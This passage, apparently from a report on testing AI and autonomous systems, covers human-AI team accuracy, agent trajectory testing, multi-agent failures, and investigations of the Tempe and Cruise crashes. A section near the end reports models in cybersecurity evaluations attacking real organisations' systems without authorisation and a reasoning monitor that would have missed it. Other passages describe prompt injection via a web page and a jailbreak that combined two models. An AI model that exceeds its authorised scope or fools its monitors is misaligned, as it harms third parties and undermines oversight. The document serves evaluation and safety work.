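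To find out why the pair falls short, testers can separate the cases in which the software was right from those in which it was wrong. Let a be the software's accuracy, k the share of its right answers that people keep, and c the share of its wrong answers that people correct. Then

joint accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × c

In this example, the software is right on 180 of 200 X-rays (a = 90%), and the radiologists keep 171 of those 180 answers (k = 95%). The software is wrong on the other 20, and the radiologists correct five of them (c = 25%). The pair is more accurate than the software alone only if the radiologists correct more answers than they spoil, so c has to exceed a × (1 − k) / (1 − a). With these numbers, they would have to correct more than 45% of the software's mistakes. If the software were only 73% accurate and k stayed the same, about 14% would be enough.

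A person who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion may have been influenced by it, or might have made the same mistake unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that helps separate these explanations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its mistake in 38.8% of consultations where they could not see the suggestion and 55.8% where they could. Seeing the suggestion may therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the agreement, though the difference was not statistically significant.

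The doctors' overall accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.6%, counting a case as correct if any of up to three diagnoses was right. They could not look anything up in either condition, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a clinic. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

A system can also mislead people by failing to flag something. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI's prompts. The study was small and contained more AI errors than readers would normally meet, but it is still a reason for caution about drawing the detector's boxes on the operator's video. Boxes around three pedestrians might help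 her notice that a fourth has none, or might draw her eyes away from the fourth. Testers need recordings of both false and missing boxes.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early synthesis of experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reports 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 points, a loss of 0.23 would be about 2.3 points.

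The result depended heavily on who was better alone. When people were, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same interface for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible reason, based on the formula for joint accuracy, is that people working with an accurate system have few mistakes to correct and many chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

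This average is a poor forecast for any particular system. The results varied widely between experiments, and most of that variation was not due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate sub-tasks in advance. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither could do alone. The delivery operator's job is also different, because she only stops the vehicle when something looks wrong and does not review each of the planner's decisions.

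In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update restricted to generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. But only 171 of the effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone, so more than nine in ten of the comparisons could not show whether the person had added anything.

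The two analyses differ on what helps. Dividing the work between people and AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, when few experiments had tried it, but was associated with better results in the 2026 update. Explanations from the AI made no difference in 2024 but were associated with a larger gain over people alone in 2026. The 2026 findings are exploratory, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

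### Medical trials

Most medical trials fit this pattern. In one that Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little.

A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), changed the procedure so that clinicians and an AI first assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted score. The procedure clearly helped the clinicians, but there is no sign that they outperformed the AI alone.

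The result of a joint test also depends on who takes part and how the system's output is displayed. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased lists removed much of the benefit. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, ordinary advice from a model raised accuracy by 5 points (confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8), and the format of the advice had a large effect. A hospital should therefore run its joint test with its own staff and the display they will use.

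The best evidence for combining radiologists with AI comes from Swedish breast screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report on a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. The AI assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with the AI, and Sánchez reports that reading workload fell by 44%.

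This shows that the new procedure is better than the old one, which is what the people running a screening programme need to know. It does not contradict the meta-analysis, because nobody tested the AI alone. The AI also decided how many people should look at each scan, instead of only offering an opinion for someone to accept or reject.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the full scenarios directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than people using their usual methods, such as a web search.

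In the transcripts, information was lost at two points. Many people left out symptoms, at least at first, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations. People then often failed to tell that condition from the wrong ones the model also mentioned. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The finding about test methods is more likely to last. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would fare, so a developer who tests with simulated users still has to test with real ones.

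### What an operator adds

Suppose that over a year the delivery vehicles, left to themselves, would fail to stop for 100 pedestrians. In 80 of these cases, the pedestrian is plainly visible on the video in good time. The other 20 are people in dark coats at dusk. The operator catches 90% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, so she prevents 72 + 4 = 76 failures. The company then installs a better detector, which removes most of the easy errors and none of the hard ones:

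| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 80 | 10 |
| Hard errors | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the operator catches | 76 | 13 |
| Failures that remain | 24 | 17 |

The operator is as skilled as before, but she now catches 43% of the errors instead of 76%. An evaluator who assumed she would still catch 76% would expect about seven failures to remain. The new detector cuts the vehicles' own errors by 70% but the failures that reach pedestrians by only 29%. As with the camera and the radar, a second safeguard adds little if both have trouble seeing the same people. The company therefore has to measure again what share of errors the operator catches whenever it introduces a new detector.

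Her 90% may not last either. Richard and colleagues summarise research on human supervision, which finds that operators pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable and are then less ready when something goes wrong. In remote supervision, the time available to intervene is one of the strongest predictors of success, and often matters more than experience. When the delivery vehicle is at top speed, even a fully alert operator can't help a pedestrian who steps out less than 17.5 metres ahead.

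The test therefore needs a realistic workload. With the new detector, the vehicles need the operator 30 times a year, or about once every 12 days. If testers stage 20 failures in an hour, they measure an operator who is expecting the next one. A better test would insert one simulated failure into each ordinary shift, at an unpredictable time and with the usual number of vehicles on the screen, while a colleague watches the real vehicles. Ten operators would face 100 such failures in ten working days. Since even one per shift is far more than they would meet in service, the result would probably still be optimistic.

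Testers should also count the harm operators cause, such as stopping a vehicle on tram tracks for a pedestrian it had already detected. An operator who stopped the vehicle at the slightest doubt would catch nearly every error but make the service useless.

### Why the path matters for agents

In another constructed example, a shop uses a software agent to handle complaints. The agent can search the order database, read the refund policy, send money through a payment service and write emails, and it keeps notes from one customer to the next. A customer reports that a 40-euro lamp arrived broken. In one run, the agent looks up the order, checks the policy, refunds 40 euros and emails the customer. In another, it refunds the money before checking whether the customer was entitled to it. In a third, it pays twice, notices, and reverses one payment.

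All three runs end with the same refund in the database, so a test of the outcome would pass them all. But the agent in the second run would also have paid a customer who was not entitled to a refund. The thing to test is therefore the trajectory. Mirto and colleagues write it as a sequence

τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), …, (s_T, a_T, m_T))

where s is the state of the agent and its surroundings at each step, a is the action taken, and m is a record of details such as the tool, the time and any handover to a person.

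Each action an agent takes changes the state it acts in next, so evaluators can't simply add up single-step scores to measure performance on a whole run. If an agent got each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, independently and with no chance to recover, it would complete 82% of its runs without a mistake. A real agent may do better by correcting itself, or worse by building on an early error. According to Richard and colleagues, studies of long tasks repeatedly find that failure comes from accumulated small mistakes rather than a single wrong answer.

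Few of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped deal mainly with whether acceptable behaviour lasts, and few describe anything like an agent at work in a shop. No person was involved in 190 of them, 175 used a simulated environment and 54 a real one, and only 40 concerned systems whose memory lasts from one session to the next. A single reviewer screened the papers and nobody independently checked how these attributes were coded, but errors in screening or coding could not explain such a large imbalance.

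### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test. They arrived at eight assumptions in four groups. Their own examples are military, but the shop's agent strains every one of them:

| Group | Assumption | How the shop's agent departs from it |
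|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each class | Two 40-euro refunds look alike, but one customer has already received a replacement lamp |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs when they design the test | The agent opens a web page that a customer links to, and the page contains instructions to pay |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and services are known before deployment | The shop adds a voucher service in the spring |
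| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | The agent's notes from the first trial lead it to skip a check in the second |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | After many complaints about one courier, the agent stops asking for photographs |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | The agent starts to favour closing complaints quickly over settling them correctly |
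| Composability | Parts behave in the whole as they did in their own tests | A policy checker tested on full emails receives summaries that omit the purchase date |
| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the authority and time to stop it | A supervisor has 300 refunds an hour to approve, or 12 seconds for each |

The web page shows why checking the format of inputs is not enough. A language model can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction, so a correctly formatted page may still take control of the agent. The row about photographs is perhaps the most awkward for a test team, because no version number changes and nothing prompts anyone to test again.

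Richard and colleagues inferred these strains from the properties of agents rather than measuring them in tests. They also worked from public documents, which may omit what experienced testers do. How badly an assumption fails depends on the system's design. If the shop erased the agent's notes after each customer, repeated trials would be much closer to independent, and the agent could not learn to stop asking for photographs.

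### When agents work together

Suppose the shop replaces its single agent with four. One reads the emails, one checks the policy, one arranges replacements and one pays refunds. Engineers can specify in advance what ordinary programs send each other, but these agents compose their messages on the spot. Richard and colleagues describe four ways this prevents engineers from inferring how the whole system will behave from how its parts behave.

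A group of agents can show emergent behavior, which nobody can trace to a single member. For example, the policy agent might keep returning unclear cases to the email agent, which writes to the customer for details and passes the reply back, until the customer has received eleven emails. Agents' decisions can also be jointly inconsistent. The replacement agent might promise a new lamp while the payment agent refunds the old one, although either decision would be fine alone.

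Errors also spread from one agent to the next. The email agent writes that the lamp "probably" broke in transit, the policy agent shortens this to "broke in transit", and the payment agent treats it as fact. Whether such an error grows or fades seems to depend more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. The last pathway is configuration, meaning that how the parts are connected affects the outcome as strongly as the parts themselves do. If the payment agent received the customer's email as well as the summary, it might notice the "probably".

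Experiments give some support to the point about configuration. Richard and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Emde and colleagues and by Orogat and Rostam, in which the choice of software framework affected performance about as much as the choice of model. Mirto and colleagues cite work by Geng and Neubig in which software-engineering agents using the same model behaved materially differently under different rules for dividing and handing over work. An organization that relies on a model's published score therefore leaves part of its system unevaluated before deployment.

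But some of the reported differences may be noise. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, whom Richard and colleagues also cite, found that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Anyone comparing two designs has to measure that variation first.

A combination of models can also be less safe than its members. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had an attacker seek harmful outputs from two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Using both together, the attacker succeeded 43% of the time. Because this was a deliberate attack, the figure doesn't predict how often a team of agents will go wrong in ordinary work. But it does show that safety tests of each member aren't enough to approve a team.

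*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies failures that occur without an attacker. According to Richard and colleagues, its taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories: faulty specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The shop's testers can use such a list to measure coverage by checking that they have provoked each kind of failure at least once. A list drawn from past failures will be incomplete, though, for the same reason that the detector's list of factors might leave out umbrellas.

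To find out whether the agents leave problems for one another to handle, testers can plant the same suspicious refund request in a single agent's work and in the team's, and compare how often anyone flags it.

### Testing an agent that chooses its own tools and inputs

Testers can limit what the shop's agent is able to do, even though nobody can list in advance everything it will read or do. The procedure starts with a written boundary covering the agent's role, tools and permissions. For example, the agent may refund an order only once, to the original card and for no more than the order's price, and may email only the customer concerned. Ordinary software should enforce these rules when the model's output is turned into a tool call. The testers then try to get the agent to bypass these rules in a copy of the shop's systems with no real money. They also plant hostile instructions in emails,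 web pages and order notes, and check that any change to the list of tools triggers retesting.

Within the boundary, testers grade both the path and the result. They judge the result by the state of the database, not by the agent's message about it. For the path, they write rules that every acceptable run must follow, such as "the order lookup comes before the refund". They leave the agent free otherwise, since there may be many good ways to settle a complaint. A computer can check such rules on thousands of runs, even if no two emails have the same wording.

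Some questions need judgement, such as whether the agent should have passed a complaint to a person. Language models can do part of the grading, but Richard and colleagues report that in the first expert-labelled benchmark for such graders, none did well on all types of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Testers should therefore show the grader what the agent did before showing it the agent's stated reasoning, and have people check a sample of its grades.

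Each task needs several runs, because an agent's path varies even more than a single output does. Suppose the testers run 50 complaints ten times each, and the agent succeeds in 450 of the 500 runs. It may always succeed on 45 complaints and always fail on the other five, in which case the engineers know what to repair. Or it may succeed nine times in ten on every complaint, in which case any customer's complaint can be mishandled, and the agent has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten runs of a given complaint. Running each complaint only once would give a score of about 90% in both cases.

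These runs are comparable only if the testers control the agent's memory. They should restore the same notes before every run, and then repeat the whole set from different starting points:

- empty notes
- a copy of the notes after a month in service
- the same copy with one false entry, such as a note that a customer's claims need no checking

A difference between the first two sets shows how the agent changed over the month. The false entry shows how much damage one bad note can do. After deleting the entry, the testers should run the complaints again, because the agent may have copied the error into a summary that nobody corrected.

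To find out why two runs differ, testers can record every tool's response in one run and feed the same responses to the agent again. Any remaining difference must then come from the agent rather than from the order database. This is an open-loop test, like replaying street video to the planner. It stops working as soon as the agent makes a call that is not in the recording, so testers still need runs in which the tools respond to the agent's actual calls.

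Testers can add faults at each handover between agents, such as changing "probably broke in transit" to "broke in transit" or removing the purchase date, and see which agent detects the error and how far it spreads. Once the agents are in service, the shop can keep a frozen copy of the tested system, with payments disconnected, and send it a sample of live complaints each month. If the two systems begin to treat similar complaints differently, the original test results no longer describe the live system.

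### Where conventional tests still work

Much of what surrounds an agent is still ordinary software. Mirto and colleagues conclude that component tests remain valid for parts whose outputs depend stably on their inputs, as do interface tests at the boundary with each tool. Hazard analysis works for a particular tool or handover, and change control for versions of models and tools. None of these methods by itself supports a claim about an agent's whole trajectory.

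How much testers can check depends partly on how the system is designed. In a pipeline, where the agents always act in the same order, testers can check each handover in turn, much as they did with the vehicle's detector, tracker and planner. If the agents choose which agent to call next, the same complaint can take a different route each time, and there may be no standard route to compare it with.

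The shop can also enforce its most important rules outside the agent. If the payment service refuses a second refund on the same order, a tester can confirm this in an afternoon by sending it two requests, without running the language model. The result holds until a programmer changes the payment service, regardless of what the agent has read, remembered or received from another agent. Testers still need to run whole complaints to check for other failures, because the agent may refund the wrong customer or refuse a valid claim.

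## Accidents and test failures in which the system was misunderstood

Hypothetical examples such as the delivery vehicle show how a team might misunderstand its system, but they aren't evidence that real teams do. Investigators have published detailed accounts of several failures, including two crashes and a series of security tests, in which developers or testers were wrong about how the system or its surroundings fitted together.

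### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified the pedestrian as the car approached at about 71 km/h:

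| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
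| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

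The sensors detected the pedestrian 107 metres away, so a component test that checked only whether the software detected something would have passed. But whenever the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It then relied on what such an object typically does, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to travel along its lane. The software also did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crossing might intend to cross. It could predict that she would cross only from her movement, and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

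Uber deliberately made the software wait one second before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. If a crash was still avoidable after that, the car would brake at up to 7 m/s². In the most dangerous situations, when a crash was no longer avoidable, the car would only sound an alarm and slow down gradually.

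Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once under this limit, it would still have hit her at more than 50 km/h. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little under 40 km/h.

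The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking for pedestrians could have provided a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brake module had no way to decide between conflicting commands.

That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before it. The software did not alert her when the braking delay began. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding.

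This was more than one employee's misconduct, because Uber could have expected its operators to be inattentive. It had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. It rarely checked the videos from its driver-facing cameras, yet it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in under a year. Experiments on human supervision also suggest that such inattention is predictable.

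Uber had chosen the delay, the disabled Volvo system and the single operator, so its mistake was about how they worked together. A control and feedback description would have shown that the software relied on an operator it had not alerted, while the only other automatic braking was off. A data-flow description would have shown that the path predictor lost a pedestrian's history when her classification changed. Knowledge of operating conditions was also divided within the company. Uber trained operators with pedestrian dummies that crossed the road outside marked crossings, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, but the software's design did not allow for them.

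Testers could have exposed the problem by replaying recordings of somebody crossing the road, switching the classification from "vehicle" to "unknown object" and back, and checking whether the predicted path still crossed the car's. They could also have pulled a dummy with a bicycle across a closed track at night. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, did this with a standard Volvo of the same model, which avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so it probably overstates the factory system's performance.

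Uber's fleet had already driven the route about 50,000 times. Those trips provided evidence about ordinary traffic, but the company was still surprised by a pedestrian whose classification kept changing.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, where a driverless taxi operated by Cruise ran over her. The taxi stopped, but a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

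Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, investigated the cause, and Cruise (2024) included its redacted analysis in a filing to California's utilities regulator. After a collision, the taxi's software chose between stopping where it was and pulling over, partly based on which side of the car had been hit. It determined the side from the last tracked position of the object. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so close that the car itself hid most of her from its laser sensors. The sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane.

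The taxi was already in that lane and would have met the requirement by staying still. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software looked for another place to stop.

This response depended on where the software located the pedestrian, and recognising her more reliably would not have changed it. The software treated any object that was not a motor vehicle or similarly large as a possible person, so Exponent concluded that its intermittent recognition of her did not contribute to the second movement. The software never established that somebody was underneath the taxi. The taxi eventually stopped because its wheels were turning at inconsistent speeds, which the software handled as a vehicle malfunction.

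Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Yet the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, records that Cruise recalled the software the following month because it could make a car pull over when it should stay still. Both can be true if "fault" means a program departs from its design, because here the design itself was unsafe.

Cruise designed its robotaxis to pull over as a way to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stop away from traffic. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, suggests that criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking streets may have encouraged this choice. There is a trade-off, since a car that stops in traffic after every minor bump can obstruct an ambulance. Remote assistants connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it had already started moving again. A control and feedback description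 with times on its arrows would have shown that the assistants could not prevent this movement.

According to Koopman, Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the software should have tracked the pedestrian through the first collision. Testers did not need to reproduce that unusual sequence of events. They could have placed a soft dummy under or against the front of the car and checked whether the car moved off. A person can end up there in many ways, including an ordinary frontal collision, so anyone designing a car to drive away after a collision has reason to run this test.

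On a track with a correct map, a taxi in the outermost lane might have passed this test by staying still, even after wrongly recording a side impact. Testers who had read the rules for pulling over would have known to repeat the test in an inner lane. They would also have had a separate reason to check the lane labels on real streets, because the map is part of the deployed configuration.

### The articulated bus

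Another Cruise taxi had run into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco in March 2023, at about 16 km/h. Nobody was hurt. Kyle Vogt, then the company's chief executive, explained that the taxi had first detected both halves of the bus, but the rear half then hid the front half as the bus pulled out. The software kept predicting the rear half's movement from the expected path of the front half, which it could no longer see, and gave too little weight to the rear half's actual movement. As a result, the taxi braked too late.

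In this case, a component test would probably have been enough to reveal the fault. Testers could have played recordings of articulated buses to the tracking and prediction software, hidden the front half partway through, and compared the predicted position of the rear half with its measured position. This test would not have needed a planner, brakes or a track. Single pictures would not have revealed the fault, because it depended on earlier input. Testers would also have needed a reason to hide the front half, the best being knowledge that the software linked the two halves.

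A component test that included people very close to the bumper might also have caught the false side impact in the October crash. But it would have shown only that the software had identified the wrong side. Unless testers knew how the planner used that output, they would not have learned that the error could make the taxi drive off with somebody underneath.

### A test environment connected to the internet

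Testers can also misunderstand their own test environment, as happened at Anthropic. Before releasing a model, Anthropic gives it cybersecurity exercises in which it has to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. In exercises built by an outside partner, the prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four incidents, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

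Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents in July, after the company reviewed its records of earlier tests. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The deployed configuration would have shown how the real environment differed from the intended one. The prompt was a poor source for this because it recorded only what somebody believed about the network. Before each run, a short program inside the test environment could have tried to contact a harmless outside server and cancelled the run if it got an answer. This check takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the model. A description of the exercise's purpose and limits would also have revealed that none of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to target.

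Anthropic also misjudged the models' behaviour at first. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

The company changed its mind partly because of resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the record, change the evidence and see whether it acts differently. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added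 clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A third model, used for internal research, had stopped by itself once it concluded that the target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

The false description of the environment could also mislead a safeguard. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour in later tests. A monitor that relies on the model's account of its surroundings is a weak second check because it can repeat the model's mistakes.

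The configuration error does not explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 still took unauthorised actions in a test where the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it internet access.

The open connection therefore explains how the models in Anthropic's tests could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. Isolating the network would have prevented the harm, but it would not have revealed that the models would attack real systems if they could reach them. Discovering that required a different test, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted limits.

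It has since built one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Their results therefore do not show what they would do on a real network, and testers cannot responsibly let them attack one to find out.

### How much these cases can show

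Hindsight makes the missing tests look more obvious than they were. Investigators of the Tempe crash knew to ask what happened when a pedestrian's classification changed, but before the crash this was one of many questions that a careful reader of the design could have asked. Suppose Uber's testers had listed 400 possible tests from a full set of descriptions and had time for 50. Choosing at random would have given them a one in eight chance of running the right one. Even a competent team might not have chosen that test, although it was feasible.

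This objection is weakest for the cybersecurity exercises, because checking that an isolated network is really isolated is an obvious precaution that does not require predicting what a model will do. In Tempe, Uber already knew that people crossed the road away from crossings and that operators used their phones. The objection is strongest for the San Francisco crash, where testers would have had to think of a person hidden beneath the car. Even there, they might have thought of this by asking when the command to pull over could do harm.

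These failures are also public because they were serious. If 90% of all test programmes contained an important misunderstanding, and such misunderstandings had no effect on accidents, three accidents picked at random would still all involve one 73% of the time (0.9³). To find out whether understanding the structure prevents failures, researchers would need to know how often well-understood systems fail and how often misunderstood ones work without harm, but nobody appears to have counted either.

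The sources also have different interests. The NTSB is an independent agency, but the simulations of how other software would have handled the Tempe crash came from Volvo and Uber. Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on information from Cruise. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main report, to which Exponent's analysis is attached, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. The account of the second movement is damaging to Cruise, so this is less reason to doubt it than to doubt the statement that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Anthropic investigated its own models, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

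The cases are good evidence of how particular parts combined to cause harm, because logs and reruns show this in detail, but they cannot show how often it happens. Test teams could help estimate the frequency by recording the misunderstandings they find before anyone is hurt, including harmless ones, and noting whether a diagram, a log or an ordinary test run revealed each one.

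## Reaching a judgement and deciding when it expires

Before the delivery vehicle goes into service, its evaluators have to combine a recall figure, simulator results, track runs and tests of the operators. Averaging them would make no sense, because a perfect record on the track doesn't compensate for a detector that never detects people in certain coats. The track runs measure what the city cares about, but only for a few dummies in one place. The component and integration tests help evaluators decide whether the results would hold for other people on other streets.

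An assurance case puts that reasoning in writing. According to Richard and colleagues, a claim without evidence gives people unfounded confidence, and evidence without a claim comes from unfocused testing. They add that if both exist but no sound argument connects them, the case looks convincing even though nobody has examined the inference from one to the other.

### An assurance case for the delivery vehicle

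Suppose the company has repaired two faults that its earlier checks found. The video software now has its own processor, and the operator's stop signal goes directly to the brake controller. The company claims that on its listed routes, in dry daylight, the vehicle stops in time for more than 99% of pedestrians who step out at least 12 metres ahead. It offers four pieces of evidence:

- On street video of 600 different pedestrians, the detector never missed anyone four times in a row.
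- When testers deleted up to three boxes in a row from recordings, the planner kept braking.
- The detector processed five pictures a second all day, even where the mobile signal was weak.
- The vehicle stopped in all 299 track runs at top speed, with a dummy stepping out 12 metres ahead.

The company leaves the operator out of the case, because at top speed she can't help anyone who steps out less than 17.5 metres ahead.

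The argument has to include reasons why these results apply to real streets. Richard and colleagues point out that test evidence comes from a particular system, under particular conditions, at particular sampled points, using particular measures. This evidence supports a claim about the system in service only as far as each of these matches reality.

| What has to match | On the track | In service | Does the result carry over? |
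|---|---|---|---|
| System | One vehicle with detector version 7 | Ten vehicles | Yes. The checksums match, and the team measured the brakes on all ten |
| Conditions | Dummies, around noon | People, from morning to evening | Partly. The video shows 600 people's clothes and movements, but no low sun |
| Situations | One pedestrian, 12 metres ahead | Any number, 12 metres ahead or more | Partly. Extra distance gives more time, but the tracker confuses people in groups |
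| Measure | The vehicle stopped before the dummy | Nobody gets hurt | No. A bus could hit the vehicle from behind |

A city official who saw only "299 out of 299" would miss the last three problems. The company can run more tests, with low sun and groups of dummies, or narrow the claim to exclude the early morning, the late afternoon and the school routes when school lets out. The company also needs a separate claim about unnecessary braking.

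Small doubts add up in such an argument. If an evaluator is 95% sure of each of four steps and the doubts are unrelated, they should be only about 81% sure that all four hold. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends assurance cases partly because they link requirements, design and evidence, but warns that they take a lot of work and that the overall confidence in one is hard to assess. Showing the city the table is probably more useful than giving it a single percentage.

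### From the simulator to the road

The company now wants to extend its claim to harder situations, and it can afford to try most of them only in a simulator. Freeman and Wach carry such results over with conditional probabilities, the same rule that their research group proposed for the cheap and expensive drones:

P(road pass) = P(road pass | simulator pass) × P(simulator pass) + P(road pass | simulator fail) × P(simulator fail)

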